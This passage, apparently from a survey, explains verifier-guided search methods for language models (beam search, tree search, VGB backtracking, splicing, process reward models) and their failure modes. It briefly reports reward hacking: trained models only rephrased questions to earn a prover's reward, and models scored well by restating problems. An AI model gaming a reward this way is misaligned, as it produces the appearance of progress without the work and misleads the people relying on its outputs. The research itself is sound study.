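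A small sample overestimates the probability of the junk steps it contains. Suppose the right path starts with two steps of probability 1% each, and the remaining probability at the first step is spread over a billion junk steps. Among 625 draws, about six are the right step and the rest are junk steps that appear once each. Each sampled junk step has a true probability of about one in a billion but an estimated probability of 1/625, or 0.16%. If every junk step has two equally likely continuations, each resulting two-step prefix has an estimated probability of 0.08%, compared with about 0.01% for the right one. A beam of two or more keeps enough junk steps after the first step that their continuations fill the beam and displace the right path after the second.

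The remedy is confidence filtering, which drops, before the ranking, any continuation whose estimated probability is below a threshold. In their theorem, He and colleagues set the threshold slightly below the right token's true probability. A threshold just under 1% removes every step that appeared only once in 625 draws. They prove that with this filter the number of draws needed per prefix is nearly proportional to C instead of C², if the answer's length and the right path's lead over its rivals are fixed. Their bound also grows with the square of the answer's length.

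The lower bound may not apply to real tokens. It requires C to be at least 50 and much smaller than the fourth root of the vocabulary size, which implies a vocabulary well above six million, while language models typically have around 100,000 tokens. The condition is easier to meet if each step is a whole line, because there are far more possible lines than tokens.

A more important restriction on the positive result is that the right path must be more probable than every rival prefix of the same length, at every length. He and colleagues show that some condition of this kind is necessary. Without it, there is a problem on which a beam of one loses the right answer at least three-quarters of the time, however many draws it makes. The right answer can be very improbable, as long as every other answer is less probable. The 24 puzzle fails this test at the first line if the model writes 8 ×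 3 more often than 8 ÷ 3. The theorem therefore does not cover answers that are less probable than their rivals under the base model.

The practical version of the filter could make the problem worse. Since nobody knows the right token's probability in advance, He and colleagues' experiments set the threshold at 0.3 times the share of the most common continuation. In the puzzle, where 8 ÷ 3 comes up once in a thousand attempts, this filter would usually remove it if any other opening had a probability above about 0.33%.

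The final reward model must also be extremely accurate, because the guarantee multiplies its error by the square root of the sequence-level coverage coefficient. For a path with probability 10⁻²⁰, that factor is 10¹⁰, so even a very small error makes the bound useless. The main study's experiments use a simulated language model. Filtering helped most when a single attempt succeeded 1% of the time, and less at 5% and 30%. Best-of-100 would find an answer with a 1% success rate in most runs, so these simulations don't test extremely improbable answers.

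### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search keeps every prefix it has generated, along with the number of visits to each and the average score of those visits. Each round starts from the empty prefix and moves down the tree, choosing the continuation with the highest sum of average score and an exploration bonus, which is large for continuations with few visits. At the edge of the tree, the search adds a new step, scores it with a value function or by completing the answer, and updates the averages of all the prefixes above it.

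The search never deletes a branch. A right prefix with a poor score gets fewer visits, but its bonus grows as the search visits other branches, so the search eventually returns to it. This can take a long time. In Example C.1 with 40 bits, the values in the first half are all around a millionth, so a bonus of ordinary size outweighs them and the tree grows almost evenly in all directions. The search takes about a million rounds to reach the midpoint, where the scores begin to favour the right branch.

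Going back to a prefix helps only if the search can also draw new continuations from it. If the search limits each prefix to a fixed number of draws, more rounds won't find a rare step that those draws missed.

### Particle filtering

Like beam search, particle filtering (also called sequential Monte Carlo) keeps a fixed number of prefixes, but it chooses the survivors at random. It extends each prefix, or particle, by one step and weights it by how much that step raised or lowered its estimated value. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so high-weight prefixes get several copies and low-weight ones usually disappear.

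The random choice makes a large difference in Example C.1. With 1,000 particles, about a third open with 0 and survive the first round, in line with their values. The share stays at about a third on average through the second half, where particles that write a 1 disappear and copies of the others replace them. The final set almost certainly contains an answer worth 1, whereas beam search would need to keep more than 524,288 prefixes to find one.

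A particle filter cannot recover a prefix once every copy of it is gone. A correct prefix with a hundredth of the average weight gets 0.01 copies on average, so the filter loses it about 99% of the time. Rohatgi and colleagues note that these methods typically do not backtrack and have no guarantees for finite computation. It is an open question whether they can match the guarantees of a method that backtracks.

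### VGB: a random walk that can go back

Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It keeps one prefix, like stepwise rejection sampling, but it can remove the latest step as well as add a new one. At each prefix it gives every possible move a weight:

- going back one step: V̂(prefix)
- adding a step: p(step | prefix) × V̂(prefix + step)

The walk then chooses a move at random, with probability proportional to the move's weight. It cannot move backward from the empty prefix or forward from a finished answer. Half the time it stays where it is, a standard technique for making its long-run behaviour converge.

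In the 24 puzzle, suppose the model opens with 8 × 3 half the time and the value function wrongly gives that opening a value of 0.01 instead of zero. Its weight, probability times value, is 0.005. The right opening, 8 ÷ 3, has a probability of 0.001 and a value of 0.3, so its weight is 0.0003. If the other openings have zero weight, stepwise rejection sampling chooses 8 × 3 in 94% of runs and cannot undo it. VGB's first move is 8 × 3 just as often. But if the value function correctly gives zero to every continuation, the only move with any weight is back to the start, where VGB chooses an opening again.

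Backtracking also corrects the bias from inaccurate scores. If V̂ is too high for a prefix, the walk enters that prefix too often, but it also leaves too often, because the same estimate is the weight for going back. These effects cancel exactly in the long run, so the walk visits each finished answer in proportion to its base-model probability times its final score, regardless of scoring errors at unfinished prefixes. Rohatgi and colleagues adapted the method from Sinclair and Jerrum's 1989 random walk, which turns approximate counting into approximate sampling.

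Allowing the search to go back adds moves. With exact values, the weight for going back equals the total weight for going forward, so each move is equally likely to go back or forward. Not counting pauses, the walk takes H² moves on average to first reach a finished answer of H steps. For 20 steps, that is 400 moves, compared with 20 for a search that only goes forward.

Theorem 4.1 gives the formal guarantee. It assumes that finished answers have exact scores, and that every estimated value is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true one in either direction. The walk runs for a number of moves that grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

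H² × (1 + ε)⁴ × log(1/δ)

It then ends on a finished answer with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). When it does, the distribution of its answers is within δ of the target in total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give any event). Each move takes a number of draws roughly proportional to the step-level coverage coefficient, so the number of draws does not depend on the much larger sequence-level coefficient.

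A run often ends on an unfinished prefix, and repeating runs until one succeeds takes around H³ moves in total. Rohatgi and colleagues say a known modification reduces this to H². If every estimate may be wrong by a factor of two, the (1 + ε)⁴ term makes each run 16 times as long, whatever the answer's length. In stepwise rejection sampling, by contrast, errors of that size can accumulate with every step.

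The assumption about errors is hard to meet when the right answer is improbable. In the 20-step example, the estimate after the right first step has to be within a constant factor of 10⁻¹⁹. A second theorem requires the errors to be small only on average, but it gives the weaker guarantee that most right answers are not much rarer in the walk's output than in the target distribution. The running time in this theorem grows as H⁵.

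Even then, the value function's errors have to be small on average over right answers. Training on the base model's samples tends to make them small on average over those samples instead. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can succeed with that guarantee alone. The prefixes of an extremely improbable answer almost never occur in the samples, so a value function can be badly wrong about all those prefixes and still have a tiny average error.

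In one test of VGB with a learned value function, the researchers trained a small language model on sequences of 32 brackets, in which square brackets appeared with probability 0.8 and round ones with probability 0.2. The model completed ordinary sequences almost perfectly but did much worse after prefixes with many round brackets. The researchers fixed a prefix of 16 round brackets and trained a value function on 10,000 of the model's completions. They compared VGB with blockwise best-of-N and blockwise rejection sampling at various block lengths and numbers of candidates, up to a maximum of 32 to match VGB's use of the base model. None of these settings beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of distinct correct completions.

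In a second experiment, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small open model, wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. VGB and stepwise rejection sampling both had exact scores for finished answers, so the experiment compared how closely their correct answers followed the target distribution. VGB's error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 69.8 (standard error 8.0), compared with 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for stepwise rejection sampling. The gap is a little over twice its standard error. The two methods were about equal on the types of object in the test cases and on the share of distinct outputs, which was 37% for both.

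These experiments mostly measure the variety and balance of correct answers, not whether a search can find one that the base model would almost never write. A synthetic task with parity puzzles comes closer to testing that. The researchers designed it so that the value function would be hard to learn at many positions and easy at others, which produces the late feedback described earlier. VGB found a correct answer faster than stepwise rejection sampling, and its advantage grew with length. In general, though, Rohatgi and colleagues say that VGB's benefits largely require extra computation.

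### Splicing answers together

All these procedures extend a prefix by sampling the next step from the base model. A step that the model rarely generates after that prefix therefore takes many samples to find, even if the model often generates it elsewhere. Splicing avoids this extra sampling by copying steps from one attempt into another.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, combine ordinary extension with four splicing operators:

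- Combination takes the beginning that two attempts share, then adds the rest of the first attempt followed by the rest of the second.
- Deletion removes one step from the middle of an attempt.
- Translocation replaces one step of an attempt with a step from another.
- Crossover joins the beginning of one attempt to the later part of another.

In the 24 puzzle, a failed attempt might begin with 8 × 3 = 24, then use the remaining 8 and 3 to write 8 ÷ 3 = 8/3. The model may be far more likely to write 8 ÷ 3 as a second line than as a first. Translocation could copy that line to the start of another attempt, where the search could extend it to the solution. The Nᵀ ceiling on how far selection can raise an answer's probability doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the base model generated each step from the steps that precede it in the answer.

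The search can save many tries by finding the two halves of an answer in separate attempts. As with a verifier that checks each step, the numbers of tries needed for each half then add instead of multiplying. But the second half has to make sense after a beginning it was not written for, and the verifier has to recognise a good second half in an attempt that failed.

For that purpose, the backward part of Xu and colleagues' search has the model break the problem into sub-goals, each with its own check. An attempt's score combines the check on the whole problem with the checks on the sub-goals. When splicing two attempts, the search favours pairs that satisfy different sub-goals. It adds every new attempt to a pool and keeps the old ones, so a later step can return to them. Between 70% and 80% of its steps are ordinary extensions, depending on the task.

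One of their examples is the question of which record label belongs to the artist who originally recorded *Back to Bedlam*. Two attempts reached wrong answers, but one had noted a connection with Custard Records. Translocation put that piece of reasoning into the other attempt, which then correctly answered Custard Records.

### The entropy-shell argument

Xu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect splicing to reach answers that extension rarely reaches, though they describe it as an intuition rather than a formal theory. As described earlier, sampled texts tend to have about the surprisal that is normal for the model. Xu and colleagues define a shell containing the texts of T tokens whose total surprisal is within εT of its expected value. Under an assumption about next-token entropy, the chance that a sampled text falls outside the shell shrinks exponentially with T. Splicing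 joins pieces that the model did not write together, which raises the expected surprisal and can push the result outside the shell.

Xu and colleagues summarise the first part as a result about both generation and tree search, but they prove it only for texts sampled from the model without selection. It need not hold when a verifier selects which steps to keep. Suppose that in the 20-step example the base model puts the other 90% of its probability at each step on a single wrong continuation. The entropy is then about 0.33 nats per step, so a whole answer has an expected surprisal of 6.5 nats. With ε at 0.4, the shell extends up to 14.5 nats and contains about 99% of ordinary samples. The right path has a surprisal of 46 nats, far outside the shell, but with a perfect verifier, a search that only extends prefixes finds it in about 200 draws.

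If ordinary samples leave the shell with a probability of at most e^(−cT), then by the Nᵀ ceiling, a search that chooses among N candidates per token leaves it with a probability of at most (N × e^(−c))ᵀ. Once N is larger than e^c, this bound is above 1 and rules nothing out. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a shell one nat per token wider than the minimum the proof allows, the constants in the proof give c ≈ 0.0015, so choosing between just two candidates per token is enough to make the bound useless. A search may still stay inside the shell, depending on which candidates its verifier scores highly, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

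The shell in the proof is also much wider than the phrase "narrow entropy shell" suggests. The proof requires ε to be larger than the highest next-token entropy at any prefix after the first token, and the average entropy can't exceed that maximum. For long texts, the shell therefore extends from zero surprisal to more than twice the expected surprisal.

Xu and colleagues' result about escaping the range of text a model typically samples requires many splices. They assume that each token carries at least ρ nats of information about the next one, and show that m cuts raise the expected surprisal by at least mρ. The guarantee holds only when mρ exceeds εT + log 2. With ρ at 2 nats and ε at 0.5, a text of 500 tokens would need at least 126 cuts, each joining pieces from different samples, while a single crossover makes only one cut. The guarantee also requires each piece to stay at its original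 position, and it does not cover combination or deletion.

They also measured the effect directly, which is better evidence than the proof. They sampled 4,000 solutions to mathematics problems from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and defined an empirical shell as the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of surprisal, from 0.079 to 0.301 nats per token. By definition, about 10% of ordinary samples lie above this range. Of 1,000 new extensions, 10.2% did, compared with 33.0% of direct splices and 27.3% of cases where the model rewrote a continuation to include the borrowed material. Splicing therefore made high-surprisal texts about three times as common. But no verifier selected the extensions, so the comparison doesn't show that splicing goes further than extension guided by a verifier.

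High surprisal also doesn't indicate correctness. A splice can be surprising because it joins two useful ideas or because its second half contradicts its first. Xu and colleagues make the same point and rely on the sub-goal checks to tell the two cases apart. When they removed those checks in an ablation on logic puzzles, a model trained on the search's output performed close to or below one trained the ordinary way.

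### What splicing achieved in practice

Xu and colleagues tested their search, without further training, on two kinds of task. The first was open-ended geometry problems, for which GPT-5 wrote programs to find good arrangements. They added their method to ShinkaEvolve, an existing system that improves programs by repeatedly modifying them, and gave each run 100 generations and $50 of model use. One problem was to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Adding the method raised the average sum over three runs from 2.478 to 2.623. The best run reached 2.632, slightly below the human record of 2.634 and the 2.635 reached by AlphaEvolve, a closed system that uses much more computation.

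The gains elsewhere were smaller. For circles in a rectangle, the average rose from 2.332 to 2.349. In a problem about placing 13 points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible, it rose from 0.023 to 0.026, compared with a human record of 0.0306. When two open-weight models were used in place of GPT-5, the square-packing average rose from 2.558 to 2.617 with one and from 2.458 to 2.565 with the other.

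The second test used the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME) and LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Each search method had the same budget per problem, which for the splicing method was 64 calls to the model. The models were three sizes of Qwen3 with extended reasoning mode turned off. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs.

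| Method | AIME, 4B | AIME, 8B | AIME, 14B | LiveCodeBench, 4B | LiveCodeBench, 8B | LiveCodeBench, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 15.6 | 13.9 | 33.9 | 26.3 | 24.9 | 28.3 |
| Majority vote | 28.3 | 38.3 | 46.7 | 27.8 | 26.3 | 29.4 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 30.0 | 38.3 | 43.3 | 30.6 | 30.3 | 34.0 |
| Bidirectional evolutionary search | 30.0 | 39.4 | 49.4 | 31.9 | 33.1 | 37.1 |

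On LiveCodeBench, the new method beat tree search by 1.3 to 3.1 percentage points. On AIME, it beat majority voting by an average of 1.8 points, or about one problem out of 60. Tree search averaged slightly below majority voting on AIME, but its verifier was the same language model, prompted to judge its own steps. A better verifier might change that result.

None of these tests directly measures the splicing that the entropy argument describes. Moving pieces of a program or a tightly connected mathematical solution usually breaks it, so Xu and colleagues showed the model earlier attempts and asked it to write a new one. On AIME, even "extension" meant generating a fresh solution. The model wrote every token of the new answers, with the earlier attempts or their failed checks in its prompt. An answer that is very improbable given the problem alone may be quite probable given that extra material.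 Xu and colleagues did not run the geometry, AIME or LiveCodeBench tests without the operators, so the gains could come from the sub-goal checks, the earlier attempts in the prompt, or both.

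## What the process verifier knows and where it fails

A search can keep many prefixes, return to old ones or splice them together, but it needs the verifier's scores to choose among them. Those scores come from four main sources: human labels, completions sampled from the base model, completions sampled from a different model, and exact rules. Scores from different sources measure different things, and some become useless when the base model almost never succeeds.

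### Where the scores come from

Lightman and colleagues collected the best-known human step labels, on solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. The published labels, PRM800K, number about 800,000 and cover 75,000 solutions. They trained a verifier to predict whether a person had marked each step correct, using each solution only up to the first incorrect step. They scored a whole solution by multiplying its step scores, which estimates the chance that every step is correct. When the verifier chose among 1,860 complete answers per problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome verifier trained on different data. They did not use the verifier to guide a search through unfinished answers.

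Human labels are expensive, so many later researchers have instead sampled completions, called rollouts, from the base model and used their rewards as the training target. Rohatgi and colleagues describe the usual method as a regression that minimizes the average squared difference between the verifier's scores and the final rewards. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the scores converge to the exact value function.

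*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to turn rollouts into labels. A soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed, and a hard label is 1 if any of them does. With eight rollouts, a prefix with a value of 0.05 has an average soft label of 0.05 but gets a hard label of 1 about 34% of the time.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's score should include the change it makes to the chance of success, which they call progress. Suppose one step lowers a prefix's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, while another raises a second prefix's chance from 0.20 to 0.40. A beam search that ranks by value prefers the first, although that step made things worse. Setlur and colleagues measure progress with rollouts from a separate model, called the prover, and add it to the base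 model's own value:

score = value under the base model + α × progress under the prover

where α sets the weight on progress.

Exact rule checkers need no training. A parser, for example, can reject a program as soon as its text breaks the grammar. Rohatgi and colleagues treat this kind of check as a weak value function, because it passes every prefix that hasn't yet broken a rule, even if the prefix can't be extended to a correct output.

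### Flat value functions

Rollouts are informative only where the base model sometimes succeeds. In the example of 20 steps with a one-in-ten chance each, the table shows how often eight rollouts from a correct prefix would include at least one success.

| Right steps so far | True value | Chance of a success in eight rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.1 | 57% |
| 18 | 0.01 | 7.7% |
| 17 | 0.001 | 0.8% |
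| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 | 10⁻¹⁹ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

For most of the path, the right prefix therefore gets a label of zero, just as a wrong one does. A value function trained on these labels gives both the same value where the search most needs to tell them apart. This failure is hard to detect from the training error, because a function that outputs zero for every prefix has an average squared error of only s, here 10⁻²⁰, on the base model's samples.

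The right prefixes are also missing from the training data. Chen and colleagues trained their verifier on 225,000 sampled solutions. Even if all of those were for this one problem, the chance that any started with the ten right steps would be about 1 in 44,000.

A learned verifier can still score such a prefix correctly if it generalises from other problems. After training on many puzzles like the 24 puzzle, it might give high scores to openings that create a useful fraction, even if no rollout for this puzzle ever succeeded. But its accuracy on common prefixes doesn't show how well it generalises to rare ones.

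Early scores also seem weaker on ordinary problems. Chen and colleagues found that a verifier trained on step correctness was better at detecting errors early in a solution, while a value model, trained on future success, was better later.

Human labels avoid the flatness problem because a person can judge a step without waiting for the base model to finish the answer. The main drawbacks are that labelling takes labour and that the labels don't show how promising a step is, since a correct step may lead nowhere. A stronger language model can do the labelling instead. Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to mark individual steps as correct or incorrect, which saves labour but may pass that model's mistakes on to the verifier.

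Rule checkers also avoid the problem, since their output doesn't depend on how improbable a prefix is. But they need a task with formal rules, and they usually check only validity. For the 24 puzzle, a program could determine whether any prefix can still reach 24 by trying every way to combine the remaining numbers, though the same program could solve the whole puzzle without a language model.

Progress scores distinguish good steps from bad ones only if the prover can succeed where the base model fails. Setlur and colleagues point out that progress measured under a poor base model is close to zero at most steps, because the chance of success is close to zero both before and after the step. A very strong prover also gives good and bad steps similar scores, because it succeeds from almost any prefix.

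Their usual compromise is a best-of-K prover, which samples K completions from the base model and keeps the best one. Suppose the base model succeeds 5% of the time after one step and 1% after another, a gap of 4 percentage points. With a best-of-4 prover and a perfect final check, the gap grows to about 15 points. But if the base model's rates are 50% and 30%, a best-of-32 prover succeeds almost every time after either step, so the gap nearly disappears.

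In beam-search tests with Gemma 2B, a small open model, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. A prover doesn't have to be stronger than the base model, since the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than when it served as its own. Across model sizes, beam search with progress scores was at least 8% more accurate than choosing among whole answers with an outcome verifier.

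None of this helps in the 20-step example, because when the base model's chance of success, p, is tiny, a best-of-K prover succeeds with probability about K × p. Best-of-4 therefore raises 10⁻¹⁹ only to 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. A different model that can finish the answer would provide useful scores, but much of the information guiding the search would then come from that model.

### How errors compound over many steps

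Suppose the verifier has a 5% chance at each step of permanently rejecting the only correct continuation. Over 20 steps, the search stays on the right path with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, however many continuations it draws. Over 200 steps, the chance falls to about 1 in 29,000. A learned verifier normally gives identical text the same score, so drawing a rejected line again doesn't help, although a different wording might pass.

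Wrong acceptances can do even more damage. If 80% of the steps the verifier accepts are useful, a search that follows a single path has about a 1% chance (0.8²⁰) of making 20 useful choices in a row.

A verifier can have this problem and still look accurate. In the 20-step example, nine out of ten proposed continuations are wrong, so a verifier that accepts every right continuation and only 2.8% of the wrong ones would produce the 80% figure. The same error rate does much more harm when the right step is rarer. The model proposes the right opening of the 24 puzzle once in a thousand attempts, so this verifier would accept about 28 wrong openings for every right one. For 80% of the accepted openings to be right, it could accept only about 1 in 4,000 wrong ones.

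A 1% chance of success is still far higher than 10⁻²⁰. If an outcome verifier can check finished answers exactly, the search can run again until it succeeds. That would take 87 runs on average, or roughly 14,000 draws, assuming that the process verifier accepts wrong continuations at the same rate after a mistake as before one, and that errors are independent between runs. If the process verifier always gives a high score to the same wrong step, repeating the search mostly repeats the mistake.

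### Distorted and delayed scores

Errors can build up even if the verifier never rejects a good step outright. In the earlier example with the letters a, b and c (Example 3.1 from Rohatgi and colleagues), the scores are at most 10% too high, and only after an a. The average mix of letters barely changes, but over 1,000 letters, stepwise rejection sampling makes the string of all b's about 10²¹ times less likely than it should be. An answer that needs many slightly underrated steps can therefore become much rarer, even though no single score is far off.

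Rohatgi and colleagues show that this build-up does not happen if the scores are consistent, meaning they are the exact values for some other target. Errors in the scores then cause errors of similar size in the output. A value function learned by ordinary regression need not be consistent, because the training does not force its score for a prefix to match its scores for the possible continuations.

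Example 3.2 is the late verifier described earlier, whose scores lag one step behind. The base model writes random bits, and the reward rises with the share of ones, so in the target distribution each bit is a one with probability 73%. All the verifier's scores are within a factor of two of the true values, but stepwise rejection sampling writes ones only half the time.

The late scores still contain information about the previous bit, which a search can use if it can backtrack. With these scores, excluding pauses, VGB's random walk backtracks from an unfinished prefix 65% of the time if the latest bit is a zero and 41% of the time if it is a one. It therefore erases zeros more often than ones, which corrects the proportions if the finished answers have exact scores.

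Backtracking can recover from the errors in both examples because every score stays within a fixed factor of the true value. But if a prefix on the right path had a score of zero, VGB would never enter it, and backtracking couldn't help.

### Small average errors that hide a rare answer

Example D.1 from Rohatgi and colleagues shows why a small average error on the base model's samples is not enough. Suppose the model writes 40 random bits. An answer earns a reward of about one millionth if its first 20 bits are zeros, and slightly more than 1 if its last 20 bits also match a hidden string. The target distribution weights answers by their reward, so the answer ending in the hidden string gets about half of the probability.

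The verifier's scores are exact for the first 20 bits. After that, it gives the same score of about one millionth to every prefix that started with 20 zeros, whether or not the later bits match the hidden string. On the path to the hidden answer, its scores are too low by a factor of three at bit 21 and by a factor of about a million at bit 40. But only one in a million of the base model's samples starts with 20 zeros, so the ratio of the true value to the estimate, averaged over all samples, is at most 1.000001.

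These scores contain no information about the hidden string, so an algorithm that relies on them alone has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it. If the algorithm can also check finished answers exactly, it still needs about half a million guesses on average.

Example D.2 does the same for errors measured as simple differences. The hidden string is 40 bits long, and only that string earns a reward. The verifier gives a score of zero to every prefix of up to 20 bits and is exact from then on. The true values in the first half never exceed about one millionth, so no score is wrong by more than that. Yet the search gets only zeros until it has guessed the first 21 bits, which takes about a million attempts on average. With exact scores throughout, it would find the string in about 80 draws.

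A value function trained on rollouts can have the same shape, with zeros early on and useful scores near the end. In the 20-step example, if the scores on the right path are zero until the eighteenth step, the search has to draw 18 right steps in a row without help, which takes about 10¹⁸ attempts.

Rohatgi and colleagues also show that if no score is wrong by more than ε × s, adding ε × s to every score is enough for the weaker of VGB's two guarantees. This condition is very demanding when the answer is rare. If s is 10⁻²⁰ and ε is at most 1, every score must be accurate to within 10⁻²⁰. The user also needs an estimate of s before the search begins.

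### Why harder search finds the verifier's mistakes

Drawing more candidates never hurts if the verifier is perfect, but an imperfect verifier has more chances to score a wrong candidate too highly. Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse this effect for beam search in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, modelling each score as the true value plus a bounded bias and random noise. A search that keeps only one prefix fails whenever even one dead end outscores every prefix that can still reach the answer.

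For example, suppose one candidate is right and its true value exceeds every rival's by two standard deviations of the noise. Half the time, the noise lowers the right candidate's score, and each rival then has at least a 2.3% chance of beating it. The search therefore picks a wrong candidate at least 9% of the time with nine rivals and at least 40% of the time with 72. A wider beam reduces the risk, because a beam of width w loses the right prefix only if w dead ends outscore it.

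Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, turn this effect into a limit on the number of candidates. In their model, one candidate among n is right, its true quality exceeds the others' by Δ, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The highest score among the wrong candidates is then inflated by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)). This exceeds Δ once n is larger than

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

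The limit is about 8 candidates if Δ is 2σ, 91 if it is 3σ, and 3,000 if it is 4σ.

A search for rare steps needs large pools of candidates, so it also needs a better verifier. In the 24 puzzle, a 99% chance of seeing the right opening takes about 4,600 draws, and by this formula the right opening's advantage would have to be about 4.1σ. For a step with a probability of one in a million, the same chance takes 4.6 million draws, and the advantage would have to be 5.5σ.

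In Dalal and colleagues' model, the best wrong candidate has a higher expected score than the right one beyond n̂. They describe n̂ as the point beyond which search is expected to degrade performance, which is a stronger claim than the model supports. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate is still no worse than choosing one at random, as long as the right candidate has the higher true quality and the noise is the same for all candidates. Search does worse than ordinary sampling only if the verifier systematically scores some wrong steps too high.

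Larger pools are risky in that case too. If one proposed step in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any right step, a pool of ten contains such a step 1% of the time, and a pool of 1,000 contains one 63% of the time. Joo and Klabjan's noise model leaves out errors shared by similar prefixes, which they treat separately.

These systematic errors are likely to be more common on unusual text. A verifier is usually trained on what the base model normally writes, but selecting for high scores moves the search towards text that the base model writes less often. Stronger selection can move it further from the verifier's training data. An extremely improbable answer is far from that data by definition, so the hidden region in Example D.1 matters in practice.

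Setlur and colleagues saw an extreme case of this exploitation when they used a strong prover's success rate as the reward in reinforcement learning. The trained models only rephrased the question. The prover could solve the problem just as well from a rephrased question, so rephrasing earned a high reward without making progress.

One response is to train the verifier on its own mistakes. Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers wrong answers that the current verifier had rated highly, and retrained it several times as labels came in. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that choosing examples this way made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient. They also retrained the model that selected the examples, but the process was unstable and the resulting verifiers were no better.

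### Process reward models under search pressure

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found that verifier-guided search outperformed repeated sampling at small sample sizes but had lost its lead by a sample size of 16. Generating more candidates at each step didn't help and sometimes reduced accuracy. The problem was worse on harder questions and on questions unlike the verifier's training data, where guidance would be most valuable.

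Dalal and colleagues compared two ways of scoring steps in a beam search on 5,975 questions from MR-BEN, a reasoning benchmark covering ten subjects. With a process reward model, widening the beam from one to four raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points for three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the same models ranked steps by how probable they found the text, widening the beam left one model's accuracy flat and lowered the others' by 5.4 and 3.9 points. The process reward model was clearly the better guide, but a beam of four considers only 16 candidates at a time, so the test doesn't show whether that advantage would hold among the thousands of candidates that a rare step requires.

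The type of question matters as much as the width of the search. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) paired a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with a larger process reward model. They classify MATH as familiar to the verifier and the other four benchmarks as unfamiliar. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, including with their own method, which is described below.

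| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | ScienceQA | CommonsenseQA | Knights & Knaves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 44.2 | 47.9 |
| Beam search on step correctness | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 | 46.0 |
| Beam search on future success | 80.1 | 43.8 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 55.0 | 58.7 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency | 81.1 | 45.0 | 70.3 | 54.5 | 64.5 | 63.1 |

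Beam search guided by step-correctness scores beat a single sample on both mathematics benchmarks but did worse on the other three, despite generating about 34 times as much text. In a separate test on 100 questions per benchmark, its accuracy on OlympiadBench and ScienceQA also fell as the search budget grew. Part of the explanation may be that correctness scores don't measure progress. Fadeeva and colleagues point out that a model can get high scores by restating the problem or listing its constraints without coming any closer to a solution.

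Their remedy is to use the scores less aggressively. The method draws a continuation from the base model and accepts it with a probability based on two scores, one for step correctness and one for future success. If it rejects five continuations in a row, it picks one of them at random, with better odds for higher scores. It builds five answers independently this way and returns the most common final result.

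Combining the two scores raised the average only slightly, to 63.1% from 62.4% with future success alone and 61.8% with correctness alone. In plain beam search, the combination reached 53.6%, better than correctness alone but worse than the 58.7% from future success alone. Most of the improvement over beam search therefore seems to come from the random acceptance and the final vote rather than the second score.

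Chen and colleagues had more success with combined scores. Their verifier, BiRM, separately scores the correctness of the steps so far and the chance of future success, and the search ranks prefixes by a weighted sum of the two. In beam searches with a total sampling size of 100, BiRM beat a correctness-only verifier by 3.8 percentage points on a 500-question subset of MATH. BiRM also did better at choosing among complete answers from a 7-billion-parameter model on Gaokao2023, questions the verifier wasn't trained for. As the number of answers rose from 128 to 512, accuracy rose from 47.7% to 50.4% with BiRM but fell from 43.6% to 41.3% with an outcome verifier.

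Joo and Klabjan use the same verifier but change which prefixes the beam keeps. Their maximin search assumes that the scores could be wrong in various plausible ways and looks for a set of prefixes that would still be good despite those errors. In practice, it balances high scores against variety, so similar prefixes that share a scoring error are less likely to fill the beam. Joo and Klabjan report an average improvement of 17–35% over ordinary search with the same process reward models, and the best result in 14 of 16 settings.

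Keeping a varied beam helps if the right prefix scores fairly high but just misses the cutoff. It helps less if the verifier scores that prefix near zero, since nothing then separates it from the many other low-scoring prefixes. The final vote in Fadeeva and colleagues' method can also reject a rare right answer. If only one of the five attempts finds it and two others agree on the same wrong answer, the method returns the wrong one.

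## Results in informal mathematics

In informal mathematics, a model writes its solution in ordinary language and formulas, and a program compares only the final answer with the known one. There are no exact rules for checking the steps, so a step-level search must use a learned verifier. The search may solve problems that ordinary sampling doesn't, solve the same problems with less computation, or do worse. Only newly solved problems can show that the search reaches answers the base model would almost never write, and only if sampling was given enough attempts at them.

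### What a fair comparison needs

Counting only finished answers omits the many steps that a search generates and later discards, as well as the verifier calls it makes at every step. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to treating whole-answer sampling and prefix search as interchangeable ways of using a single compute budget. They ask researchers to state the unit for each resource used, and to report resources separately if they have no common unit. Without this information, an improvement that comes only from generating more text can look like a benefit of search.

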